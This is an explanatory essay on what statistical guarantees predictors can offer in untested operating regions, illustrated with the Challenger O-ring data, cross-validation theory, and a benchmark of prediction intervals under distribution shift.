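# Guarantees for learned predictors in operating regions without data

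## The problem, shown on the Challenger O-ring data

A predictor is a function fitted to data that estimates an outcome for a given input. Engineers fit predictors to measurements of leakage, braking distance or battery life, then rely on them to decide whether a machine may run in certain conditions. Often nobody has taken measurements in some of those conditions. Statisticians have long asked what an engineer can guarantee there, and on what grounds. The Challenger O-ring data, a small data set from 1986, illustrate most of this problem.

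On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a teleconference about the next morning's launch of *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments against the hot gas inside. Engineers had inspected the joints after 23 earlier flights, all launched at joint temperatures between 53 and 81°F. They expected 31°F for this launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol's engineers first advised against launching below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked. After a half-hour caucus, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle flew, a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the crew died.

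Labelled data are inputs with measured outcomes, here the temperatures of past flights and the damage that engineers found afterwards. The tested region is the range of inputs that the labelled data cover, here 53 to 81°F. The new region is the set of inputs on which people will use the predictor after conditions change, and the untested region is the part of it without labelled data. If NASA had planned to launch all winter at temperatures from 31 to 60°F, that range would have been the new region, and the part below 53°F would have been the untested region. For the single launch of 28 January, the new region was one temperature, which was untested.

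### Fitting the damage record

Each flight had six field joints, three on each booster. The Rogers Commission lists nine field joints with some heat damage before the *Challenger* accident: two on the flight at 53°F, one each on the flights at 57, 58 and 63°F, one on each of two flights at 70°F, and two on a flight at 75°F. The other sixteen flights had no heat damage in their field joints.

Logistic regression turns such counts into a curve. It assumes that on a given flight every ring has the same chance p of damage, independently of the others, and that the logarithm of the odds changes in a straight line with the temperature t:

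ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·t

The fitted a and b are the values that make the observed counts most probable. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* gives a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so each degree of cooling multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12. At 53°F, p = 0.26. At 31°F, the log-odds are 5.085 − 0.1156 × 31 = 1.50, so p = 0.82, or about five damaged rings out of six.

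A second published version of the counts gives a = 11.663, b = −0.2162 and p = 0.99. The chance that a ring escapes damage at 31°F is 0.007 on this curve and 0.18 on the first, a factor of 26. The two versions have 9 and 11 damaged rings out of 138, and they differ mainly on the flight at 53°F, which has two damaged rings in one and five in the other. The Toronto analysis agrees with the lower count. The Rogers Commission's flight-by-flight table has five entries for that flight, two of them for nozzle joints, so the five may come from counting rings outside the six field joints. Whichever count is right, the choice of count for this coldest flight changes the estimate at 31°F more than any flight in the seventies could.

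The launch temperature was also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the inquiry's findings that the air was at 36°F at launch, and the Commission later calculated local joint temperatures as low as 28°F, give or take five degrees. The curve with p = 0.82 at 31°F gives 0.78 at 33°F and 0.92 at 23°F, the two ends of that range.

Nobody discussed this arithmetic during the teleconference. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, which had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. A Montana State University case study deliberately repeats this mistake by fitting a straight line to only the seven damaged flights. Chance alone would produce a slope at least as steep more than half the time (p-value 0.57). A line fitted to all 23 flights has a p-value of 0.005. The undamaged flights make the difference because they all launched at 66°F or warmer.

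### From a damaged ring to a lost shuttle

Damage to one ring did not necessarily mean disaster, since every joint had a second ring behind the first, and all the earlier crews had come home. Estimating the risk to the crew therefore also requires estimating how likely ring damage is to lead to disaster. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) did this and put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to "at least 2%". The analysis used data from flights before the launch, but it was done after the accident, when the failed part was known and cold was the suspected cause. An analyst in 1985 would have had many other parts and variables to consider.

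*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a 1988 National Academies Press review of shuttle risk, sets out the same kind of calculation step by step.

| Step in one joint at 31°F | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas erodes the primary ring | 0.95 (90% interval 0.5 to 1.0) | Logistic fit, extended to 31°F |
| Gas blows past the eroded ring | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
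| The gas erodes the secondary ring | 0.286 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| The eroded secondary ring fails | Unknown, call it q | No such failure before *Challenger* |

The product is 0.0792·q for one joint, so the probability of at least one failure among six joints is 1 − (1 − 0.0792·q)⁶. With q = 0.25 this gives 0.11, and the appendix reports a 90% interval of 0.010 to 0.118. The upper end looks too low because it barely exceeds the best estimate, although a factor estimated from two cases in seven could easily be double its estimated value. Uncertainty about q is a larger problem. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that if a primary ring in a field joint failed to seal, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Read literally, that means q = 0.5, which raises the answer to 0.22, and q = 1 raises it to 0.39. The review committee offered the exercise as an illustration of a process and warned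 that realistic uncertainty about q would make the interval much wider.

A student project by Jackson also attributes the factors 0.292 and 0.286 to the 1989 paper, so the two calculations probably share most of their structure. Dalal and colleagues also replace their single figure with a distribution for the failure probability, whose mean at 31°F is at least 0.16 and whose median is at least 0.13. The 1988 appendix puts the historical rate of catastrophic failure for mature solid rocket motors at 1 in 50, or 1 in 25 for a pair. A 13% risk is about three times that rate for a pair, which would have been reason enough to postpone the launch until a warmer day.

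It is unclear how reliable the figure is, because it depends on extrapolating 22 degrees, from 53 to 31°F, when the entire flight record spans only 28. Statisticians soon argued over this extrapolation, including Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991) in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) called it an "enormous extrapolation" and argued that logistic regression is inherently deficient for forecasts outside the sampled range, where they proposed using expert judgement.

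### What past flights can check

An analyst today would normally test the curve on held-out data before trusting it. Held-out data are labelled data kept out of fitting and used to score or choose predictors. For example, the analyst could fit the curve to eighteen flights and compare its predictions with the damage on the other five. The analyst can also use this score to choose how flexible the curve should be, such as whether the log-odds may bend with temperature or must follow a straight line. This is called complexity tuning, and rival models of the O-ring data differ in such choices. But every flight available to hold out took off at 53°F or above, so two curves may score equally well on all of them and still give different predictions at 31°F.

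Prediction intervals have the same problem. If the analyst predicts "at most one damaged ring" for every flight, the prediction is right for 21 of the 23 flights on the Commission's count. Its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals, is therefore 91%. Conformal prediction sets interval widths from held-out errors and guarantees a chosen coverage without assuming anything about the shape of the curve. But the guarantee requires the held-out and new points to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The 23 past flights could perhaps be treated as exchangeable with each other, but the launch of 28 January could not be treated as exchangeable with them, because everyone knew in advance that it would be far colder than all the others.

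A method can also abstain, either by declining to predict or by returning an interval of infinite width. With six rings, the widest possible interval is "between zero and six damaged", which is always correct but useless to the launch director. Thiokol's engineers in effect abstained when they concluded, in Boisjoly's words to the Rogers Commission, that "we should not fly outside of our data base". This reasoning was statistically sound and needed no estimate of the risk at 31°F. It failed in the meeting because those who favored launching thought that without such an estimate the engineers had no evidence.

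### Three things that "certified" can mean

Thiokol signed a Certification of Flight Readiness for the boosters on 9 January 1986, and the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in it. Certifying a predictor should mean something more exact than this, with a stated bound on error or failure, the probability that the bound holds, and the assumptions it depends on. Even with that definition, people use "certify" for guarantees of very different strength.

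One kind of guarantee is a bound at a single input. An example is "at 31°F, the chance of catastrophic joint failure is below 1%; the method used to compute this bound is wrong in at most one case in twenty, provided that the log-odds of damage are linear in temperature". The crew of *Challenger* needed this kind of guarantee for their own launch.

Another is an average over a region. Suppose there are ten launches, nine at 70°F and one at 31°F. The curve that gives 0.82 at 31°F gives 0.05 at 70°F, so the expected share of damaged rings over the ten launches is about 12%. A certificate of "no more than 15% on average" would be correct, even though the expected share on the cold launch is 82%. The coverage that conformal prediction guarantees is an average in this sense. It can hold exactly while the intervals repeatedly fail in one part of the region, as long as few inputs fall there.

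The most demanding guarantee limits the probability of any failure in the region, which depends on how often people use the machine there. A risk that is acceptable for one flight may therefore be unacceptable for a programme. If each launch at 60°F carried an independent 2% risk of losing the shuttle, the risk of at least one loss in 25 launches would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

If a bound holds at every input in a region, it also holds for any average over that region, and multiplying it by the number of launches gives a crude ceiling on the chance of any failure. A bound on the average, however, does not limit the risk at a particular input. Someone who reads "certified to 1%" therefore needs to know which of these guarantees the 1% refers to before asking how it was derived.

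### Three ways in which conditions change

What can be promised at all depends on how the new region relates to the data.

Sometimes the new region overlaps the tested one. For example, a plant has run a pump mostly at low speed and occasionally at full speed, and has a predictor for its bearing temperature. Next year the pump will run mostly at full speed. The distribution of inputs will change but the relation between input and outcome will not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Because the plant has some full-speed records, it can give them more weight. The right weight for each record is the density ratio, which is the probability density of its input in the new region divided by that in the tested region.

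Four of the 23 flights in the O-ring data launched at 63°F or below. If half of next season's launches fell in that range, with temperatures distributed within it as before, each of the four should count 2.9 times and each of the nineteen warmer flights 0.6 times. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted points that would carry as much information as the reweighted data. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 13, so reweighting loses about ten flights' worth of information but still leaves the analyst some to work with.

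In other cases the new region lies beyond the data. Suppose a bus company has measured the range of its electric buses between −5 and 30°C and wants to run them in a city where winter mornings reach −25°C. The physics of the battery may be the same, so this too can be covariate shift, but the density ratio now has a zero in its denominator and there are no past trips at such temperatures to reweight. The *Challenger* launch is a case of this kind. The joint design and the pressure of the pre-launch leak check were the same as on the preceding flights, but the temperature was far outside the range of earlier launches. Any prediction at that temperature had to rest on an assumption, whether that the log-odds were linear in temperature or one drawn from knowledge of rubber. Thiokol had a little knowledge of the rubber. In its 1985 bench tests, described by the Rogers Commission, a compressed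 O-ring kept contact with a receding metal plate at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. These results are good evidence that cold slows the seal's recovery, but they do not give a probability of failure at 31°F.

The remaining case is conditional shift, a change in the relation itself. Suppose a haulage firm predicts stopping distance from speed and load, and then its workshop switches to a cheaper brake pad. Lorries now take longer to stop at the same speed and load, so predictions from the old data are too short even in the middle of the tested region. The shuttle programme may have had a similar shift. When NASA raised the leak-check pressure on the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with anomalies in those joints rose from 14% to 56%, by the Rogers Commission's count, probably because the test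 blew holes in the protective putty. However, the National Academies Press appendix finds no significant effect of pressure on erosion once temperature is in the model. All four of the coldest flights came after the pressure change, so the effects of pressure and temperature are hard to separate in these data.

Thiokol had also fired three motors on test stands at 40, 45 and 49°F, and the Commission's table records no damage to any of them. If each motor had three field joints that behaved like those in flight, the chance of three firings without damage would be about 1 in 440 under the curve that gives 0.82 at 31°F. So either that curve greatly overestimates the risk below 53°F, or temperature affects motors differently on a test stand than in flight. The damage counts alone don't show which. If the engineers had accepted the firings as equivalent to flights, the tested region would have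 extended down to 40°F, and the launch at 31°F would still have been nine degrees below it.

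## What held-out selection and complexity tuning establish

Suppose an analyst has fifty candidate curves for the O-ring data. Some are straight lines in the log-odds, some bend, and some use leak-check pressure as a second input. The analyst keeps the one with the best held-out score. Good theory supports this method, and under that theory the winning score estimates the error specifically on new flights that arise in the same way as the old ones.

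### What a held-out score estimates

A loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For a forecast of "damage" or "no damage" it can be 0 when the forecast is right and 1 when it is wrong. For leakage or heating load the squared error is the usual choice. Arlot and Celisse (2010), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, measure a predictor f by its expected loss on a new observation from P, the probability distribution that produced the data:

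R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

Because P is unknown, R(f) has to be estimated. The analyst sets n labelled points aside at random, fits f to the others, and averages the loss of f over the n points. Since those n points had no influence on f, each loss has expected value R(f), and so does the average. This reasoning requires all the points to be independent draws from P.

P describes how often each input occurs as well as which outcomes follow it. Under squared error, the excess loss of f over the best possible predictor s is

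E[(f(x) − s(x))²], where x comes from P

This is the squared gap between f and s, averaged over inputs, each weighted by how often P produces it. Inputs that P never produces have weight zero. If P is the process behind the 23 past launches, a curve's prediction at 31°F has no effect on R(f), however wrong it is.

With only 23 flights, a single hold-out leaves too few for fitting and too few for scoring. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k roughly equal parts, fits the predictor k times with a different part left out each time, scores each fit on the part left out, and averages all the losses. With five folds on the shuttle record, the analyst would fit each curve to 18 or 19 flights. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024) explain in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* that this average is an unbiased estimate of the error of predictors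 fitted to the smaller sets. It therefore tends to overstate the error of the final predictor, which the analyst fits to all the data.

Iyengar and colleagues also prove that, for a wide class of methods, k-fold cross-validation is asymptotically no better than scoring a predictor on its own training data, either in bias or in how often the resulting error interval contains the true error. This doesn't justify giving up held-out data when there are 23 flights, because the theorem is about large samples and methods whose predictions barely change when one point is removed. For predictors that average over too few neighbouring points, in the same analysis, only leave-one-out, in which k equals the number of points, gives valid intervals. All these methods estimate expected loss under P.

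Complexity tuning works for a reason that also belongs to P. Suppose an analyst fits a model with D free parameters to n points by least squares, and the noise has variance σ². In several standard settings the expected excess loss is approximately

approximation error + σ²·D/n

A more flexible model has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, and the held-out score helps to find the balance. With 23 points, each added parameter raises the estimation error by σ²/23, or about 4% of the noise variance. Adding a parameter that lets the curve bend therefore reduces the total error only if it lowers the approximation error by more than that amount.

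Arlot and Celisse distinguish choosing a model that predicts well from finding the true form of the relation, which would hold at 31°F as well. They call the second goal identification. It assumes that the true form is among the candidates, and a method that is good at prediction need not be good at identification. They cite Yang's proof that, in regression, no selection procedure can both reliably find the true model and achieve the best adaptive rates of prediction error. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, adds that cross-validation tends to choose models that are too complex and can fail to choose the correct linear model even with unlimited data. A low held-out error is therefore good evidence of accuracy under P and much weaker evidence that the chosen formula is right.

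### The margin of error when choosing among K predictors

How far can a held-out average be from R(f)? If every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that needs no further knowledge of P. Let dᵢ be the loss on the i-th held-out point minus R(f). For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(d₁ + … + dₙ ≥ nε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(d₁ + … + dₙ))]

Because the points are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n factors. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), a bound that holds for any quantity with mean zero that varies over an interval of length 1, so the right-hand side is at most exp(−snε + ns²/8). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the chance that the held-out average misses R(f) by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

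Now take K predictors, all fitted without the held-out points. The chance that at least one of the K averages misses by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the analyst will accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out scores of all K predictors are simultaneously within ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)) of their true values, including the score of whichever predictor is selected. For K = 50 and 95% confidence, ln(2K/δ) = ln 2000 = 7.60, so ε is √(7.60/40) = 0.44 with n = 20 held-out examples and 0.06 with n = 1,000.

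| Candidates (K) | Margin with 20 held-out points | Margin with 1,000 held-out points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.30 | ±0.04 |
| 50 | ±0.44 | ±0.06 |
| 5,000 | ±0.55 | ±0.08 |

A selected candidate that errs on 10% of 20 points could thus have a true error rate of 54%. The margin depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so trying many of them adds little to it. Having few points widens the margin much more, and halving it takes four times as many points.

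The Hoeffding bound is loose when errors are rare because its margin does not depend on the observed error rate. If the best of fifty candidates makes no mistakes on 20 points, an exact binomial calculation limits its true error rate to 29% with 95% confidence, compared with 42% from the one-sided Hoeffding bound. Few people would deploy a predictor based on even the lower limit. Both limits are averaging certificates, which bound average error under P but do not cover any single input.

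### The optimism of the winner

The winning score is also biased, because picking the best score favors predictors that were lucky on the held-out points. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses, so that every predictor has a true error rate of 50%, and fifty predictors guess independently. On 20 held-out points, the best of them will make about five mistakes on average, an error rate of 25%. On 1,000 points, the best error rate averages about 46%.

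*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes a simulation by Adams that shows the same effect in ordinary regression. Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression, with different combinations of variable selection, transformation and outlier removal. The outcome in the data had nothing to do with the inputs, so the average p-value should have been 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables with one of two common methods gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic strategies gave averages well below 0.001.

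The solution is to score the winner on data that were not used to choose it. As Keevers notes, a single test set cannot serve both for selection and for an unbiased estimate of performance, because information leaks from it into the model. In nested validation, the analyst first sets aside an outer part of the data, then fits all fifty candidates on the remainder, scores them on an inner held-out part of it, and picks one. The analyst then scores the winner on the outer part. Repeating this with different outer parts and averaging the scores estimates the performance of the whole routine of fitting fifty candidates and keeping the best. In the coin example, the outer score would average 50%, which is the correct value.

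Nested validation uses up data at each level. On the shuttle record, holding out five flights for the outer part and four for the inner part would leave fourteen for fitting, and many such splits would leave the flight at 53°F out of the fitting set. Draper thinks ordinary cross-validation may already be infeasible in small samples, where uncertainty about the form of the model is greatest. Nested validation also corrects only for chance in which points were sampled, since its outer points still come from P.

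### Two functions that produce the same data

No such procedure can determine from the data alone how inputs relate to outcomes outside the tested region. Let T be the tested region and u an input outside it. Take any function f that might relate inputs to outcomes, and define g to equal f on T, with g(u) = f(u) + c, where c is any number. If the inputs in the data come only from T and the noise is the same in both cases, then every possible data set is equally probable under f and g.

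Everything an analyst computes is a function of the data and perhaps of some random numbers, and neither depends on whether the truth is f or g. The fitted predictors, held-out scores, folds, chosen complexity and nested estimate therefore have the same distribution under f as under g. Whatever number the analyst predicts at u, its distances from f(u) and f(u) + c add up to at least |c|, so the error is at least |c|/2 under at least one of the two truths.

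Intervals have the same limitation. Suppose a method guarantees that its interval at u will contain the true value with probability at least 95%, whatever the true function is. Since the data have the same distribution under both functions, the interval must contain f(u) with probability at least 0.95 and also f(u) + c with probability at least 0.95. It therefore contains both with probability at least 0.90, and is then at least |c| wide. This holds for every c, so the interval has infinite width with probability at least 0.90. A method can meet this guarantee only by nearly always abstaining. For a quantity with known limits, such as a probability, the interval must span the whole permitted range.

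In the shuttle data, f could be the logistic curve that gives 0.26 at 53°F and 0.82 at 31°F, and g could follow the same curve down to 53°F but stay at 0.26 below it. The 23 flights have exactly the same likelihood under f and g, and so does any held-out subset of them.

g can leave f smoothly at the edge of T and still differ from it by c a few degrees further on, so the argument doesn't depend on g having a jump or a corner, which physical relations rarely have. Excluding such a g requires an assumption about how fast the relation may change. That assumption is a useful statement about rubber or batteries, but no measurement inside T can supply it. Arjovsky (2019) makes the general point in the introduction to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, where he calls generalising to a different distribution "a problem unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand". He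 regards the choice of assumptions as the real research question. They have to be weak enough to be approximately true in practice and strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from them.

How much the argument matters depends on how conditions have changed. If the new region lies inside the tested one and the relation is the same, there is no u to apply the argument to, and the remaining problem is weighting. If the new region extends beyond the data, the argument covers the untested part. If the relation itself has changed, the argument covers every input, because old measurements have the same probability whatever the new relation is. Keevers gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which passed its checks and forecast influenza outbreaks accurately for several years before it suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong.

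### Rival models of the O-ring data

The function g above is artificial, but reasonable models of O-ring erosion also disagree outside the data. Draper compared six models of the probability p that hot gas erodes the primary ring in a joint. Three differ only in the link function, the formula that turns a straight line a + b·t into a probability. Logistic regression uses the logit link. The probit link takes the area under a normal curve up to a + b·t, and the complementary log-log link sets p = 1 − exp(−exp(a + b·t)). Two more models use the logit link and add a term, leak-check pressure in one and the square of temperature in the other. The sixth has no temperature effect, an assumption that some participants in the launch decision had favoured.

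| Model | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Probability of the model, given the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, straight line | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Logit, straight line | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Probit, straight line | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Logit with pressure | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Logit with squared temperature | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The right-hand column gives the probabilities of the six models after updating on the 23 flights, starting from equal probabilities. The first five curves are almost identical within the observed range of temperatures, but at 31°F their means run from 0.54 to 0.97. The 0.54 comes from a distribution with most of its mass near 0 and near 1, so it means roughly that the curve could go up or down. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 0.82, because Draper counts only erosion. His estimate of 0.05 for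 the last model corresponds to 7 eroded joints out of 138, whereas the Rogers Commission lists nine joints with any heat damage.

Averaging the six models gives a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.33 to 1. Dalal and colleagues, using the logit alone, got an interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper estimates that the combined result carries about as much information as observing a single joint at 31°F. The wider interval still doesn't justify the launch, since it puts even more probability on an unacceptable risk of disaster.

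Draper also reports an analysis by Lavine (1991) that drops the formulas and assumes only that joints are independent and that colder is never safer. Its best estimate for p at 31°F is the range from 0.33 to 1. The lower end is the damage rate on the flight at 53°F, where two of the six joints had damage, and the data don't lower the upper end below 1. Even 0.33 is too high for a cautious lower limit, because it ignores the uncertainty in a rate based on six joints. A 95% lower limit from that flight alone would be about 0.06. Without a formula for the curve, the flights therefore provide little information about 31°F beyond the conclusion that damage is at least as likely as at 53°F.

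When the data can't determine the link function, Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, proposes choosing it according to the decision maker's outlook. He orders probability models by how pessimistic they are and picks those consistent with that outlook, using the *Challenger* flights as a worked example. He separates uncertainty about the model within the data range from uncertainty beyond it, and says the latter "cannot be data driven". In *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (2008), an editorial on the paper, Xuming He reports that some discussants offered other definitions of pessimism, while McCullagh and Bernardo objected that the approach lacks a loss function independent of the model. That objection seems right for a launch decision, because the harm a disaster would do should influence the choice to fly but not the estimate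 of how rubber behaves. Fygenson's method does at least make explicit where the missing information comes from. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz claim that the structure of their own Bayesian model stays correct over the entire range of temperatures, but flights above 53°F cannot confirm this either.

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem later and on a larger scale. Keevers calls it "non-identifiability" and gives an example in which all the heavily fertilised crops happen to stand in the sun. A straight line in fertiliser plus a bonus for sunlight fits the yields, and so does an S-shaped curve in fertiliser alone. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term "underspecification" for the problem. They retrained neural networks, changing only the random seed, and obtained predictors with equivalent held-out scores that behaved differently in stress tests. Those networks are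 now old, but the two-functions argument does not depend on the type of predictor, so there is no reason to expect newer ones to be exempt.

### Why a preference for simpler models does not help

A rule for choosing between models that fit equally well determines which of the two errors the analyst risks, but it adds no information about u. A common and sensible rule is to prefer the simpler model, which here is f. Because the data are the same whether f or g is true, the analyst will choose f in both cases and will be wrong by c when g is true.

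It is also unclear what "simpler" means. The logit, probit and complementary log-log curves each have two parameters, and each is a straight line on its own scale but bent on the others'. Counting parameters cannot separate them, yet they give chances of 10%, 15% and 3% that a joint escapes erosion at 31°F. The simplest model in Draper's table has one parameter and no temperature effect. It makes the most dangerous prediction, though in this case the data happen to discredit it.

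Simplicity does help inside the tested region, because a model with fewer parameters picks up less noise, as the term σ²·D/n shows. This would hold even if relations usually bent sharply just beyond the measured range. If simple models do tend to extrapolate well, it is because many physical relations are regular. There are good grounds for believing that, but they have to come from evidence other than a held-out score.

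Averaging over many models is better than choosing one, but the result still depends on which models are included. Draper gives the example of a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes. A completely general model of such a sequence needs 1,023 numbers, one fewer than the count of possible sequences, and each further outcome roughly doubles this. The number of possible models grows much faster than the data, so the analyst must rule out most of them, by giving them probability zero, before the analysis begins. Draper also describes a Stanford working group that ran ten leading econometric models in 1980 to forecast the price of oil. Under the group's reference scenario, the spread of the models implied a 90% range of about $27 to $51 a barrel for 1986. The actual price was about $13. Draper later averaged over all twelve of the group's scenarios and added an allowance for forecast error, which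 pushed the lowest 1% of the distribution down to $14 and below. This distribution just about included the actual price, but only because the group had considered some unfashionable scenarios.

### Tuning and coverage on seven engineering datasets

The argument shows that tuning on the tested region cannot guarantee anything outside it, but leaves open how tuning fares in practice, where no opponent chooses the truth. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, preprint, October 2026) tested this with twelve methods that produce 95% prediction intervals, including Gaussian processes, neural networks, tree-based models and conformal methods. The seven public datasets cover concrete strength, the heating load of buildings, power-plant output, yacht resistance, the wear of naval turbines, the remaining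 life of aircraft engines, and air quality.

Each dataset has three training-test splits. A random split makes training and test points exchangeable. In the mild shift, test points cluster towards one end of a physical variable such as temperature, but overlap with the training points across its whole range. On five datasets, the hard shift leaves no overlap. For example, the methods are trained to predict the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and tested on older concrete, or trained on the coolest 75% of a power plant's hours and tested on the hottest 25%. On the other two datasets, the hard shift is mainly a change in the relation between inputs and output, caused in one by an engine fault absent from the training data and in the other by a sensor's first winter.

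Tuning used only data from the tested region, as it would have to before a real deployment. In every run, the researchers split the training rows 80/20, fitted up to twelve candidate settings per method on the larger part, and scored them on the smaller. For most methods they used the Winkler score, a penalty equal to the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, 40 times the distance by which the interval missed it. They then refitted each method with its best setting on all the training rows. The default setting was always a candidate, so a gain from tuning means an improvement over the default.

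Eight separately tuned methods, seven datasets and five random seeds give 280 pairs of a gain on the inner validation data and a gain on the test data. The rank correlation between the two gains was 0.33 under the random split, 0.40 under the mild shift and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, under the hard shift. The tuned setting beat the default in 59%, 58% and 49% of cases respectively. Validation gains were therefore a modest guide to test gains under the random split and mild shift, and about as useful as chance under the hard shift.

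Coverage declined similarly. Under the random split, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the outcomes on every dataset, close to the nominal 0.95, while some tree-based methods did worse (one averaged 0.81). Under the mild shift, the average losses were small but uneven across subgroups. The deep ensemble (five separately trained networks) covered 0.91 on average and 0.81 in its worst subgroup, and for most methods this gap was between 0.05 and 0.10. Under the hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the eleven methods that always make a prediction. The twelfth, a weighted conformal method, mostly abstained.

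Coverage fell most under pure extrapolation. The eleven methods averaged 0.46 coverage on the five datasets without overlap and 0.81 on the two where the relation had changed. Coverage under a changed relation depends on how large the change is, and the change was apparently moderate in these two datasets, so the higher average doesn't mean that a changed relation is safer in general.

The averages also hide large changes in coverage on individual datasets. A Gaussian process is a model in which a function called the kernel determines how quickly a data point loses influence with distance. When tuning replaced the default kernel on the naval dataset, the coverage of a conformal method built on a Gaussian process fell from 1.00 to 0.54. On the Energy dataset, which concerns heating, a similar replacement raised coverage from 0.25 to 0.72. Lawal and colleagues conclude that choosing a kernel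 is a decision about behaviour beyond the data, and that validation rows from within the data cannot inform it.

The evidence has several limits, but the fall in coverage is too large to attribute to any of them. Five seeds on one dataset repeat one engineering problem, so the 280 pairs are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The correlation of 0.04 combines cases of extrapolation with cases where the relation changed. Three of the seven datasets come from simulators. The tuning search covered only eight settings for most methods and three kernels for the Gaussian process, although a run without tuning gave nearly the same range of coverage under hard shift, 0.37 to 0.73. With only seven datasets, the test for differences in the ranking of methods had little power, so its null result (p = 0.63) does not show that all methods are equally good.

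### How the intervals failed

The Energy dataset, which contains simulated buildings, shows why coverage collapsed. Heating load rises with the share of glazing. The methods learned from buildings with up to 25% glazing and then predicted the load at 40%, where it averaged 25.4 kWh/m².

Tree-based methods divide the inputs into boxes and predict one value per box. Every input beyond the last division falls into the outermost box, so the prediction stops changing there. Two of these methods predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%. The intervals stopped changing too, and those of the tree-based methods covered only 2% to 4% of the outcomes. Conformal calibration did not fix this, because all the held-out errors came from buildings within the range used to fit the boxes. On the yacht dataset, where resistance climbs steeply beyond the tested speeds, none of the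 tree-based methods covered any outcomes.

Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction returns to an average value fixed in advance, and its interval widens. On Energy, its prediction returned to 21.9, which was further from the truth than the trees' prediction, but its tuned intervals still covered 48% of outcomes because they were wider. The kernel determines how much the intervals widen. On the naval dataset, the default kernel's intervals covered every outcome but were useless because they were twice as wide as the entire range of the quantity being predicted.

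The deep ensemble came closest on Energy, with 24.5. Its intervals widen where the five networks disagree. Under hard shift this disagreement tracked the errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but it was too small, and the intervals' coverage averaged only 0.60. Measurements from the new region could probably correct the scale of the disagreement. The benchmark did not try a correction learned in the tested region, so it is unknown whether one would carry over.

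### When tuned predictors do extrapolate well

An engineer may object that tuned models routinely extrapolate successfully. The ensemble, for example, predicted 24.5 when the observed value was 25.4. For the power plant, the typical prediction error in the hottest hours was only 1.4 times the error in familiar hours.

The successes are real, but each has an explanation other than the validation score. The networks in the benchmark are piecewise linear, so their predictions continue in straight lines beyond the data. Heating load keeps rising with glazing at roughly the same rate, so those predictions are close to correct. The architecture builds in the assumption that the trend at the edge of the tested region continues, whether or not the engineer has thought about it. On the yacht dataset, resistance does not continue at its old rate, and the typical error grew 70-fold. Averaged over all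 seven datasets, the deep ensemble had one of the two largest point errors under hard shift. An engineer could not have used inner validation to predict whether a trend would continue, but might have predicted it from knowledge of heat loss through windows or of how a hull makes waves at speed.

One can also defend extrapolation by its track record. If tuned models of a certain kind have done well on many earlier shifts, they may also do well on the next one. Among image classifiers, those with better held-out accuracy often also do better on shifted data. This argument is legitimate, but its sample consists of shifts rather than individual examples, and it assumes that the next shift comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Hoeffding's bound then applies with n equal to the number of shifts. For one method, chosen in advance and judged by its average rate of missed outcomes over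 seven datasets, the margin at 95% confidence is ±0.51. Reducing it to ±0.10 would take about 185 datasets, each with its own shift.

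## Holding out whole regimes instead of random points

Few engineers have records of 185 earlier shifts, but most can create a few from their own data by holding out a whole regime, which is a set of labelled points that share a condition, such as one machine, one winter or one range of speeds. A pump maker, for example, can fit its predictor without any records from one pump and then score it on that pump. This imitates the change the predictor will face in use, and the score is informative to the extent that the imitation is good.

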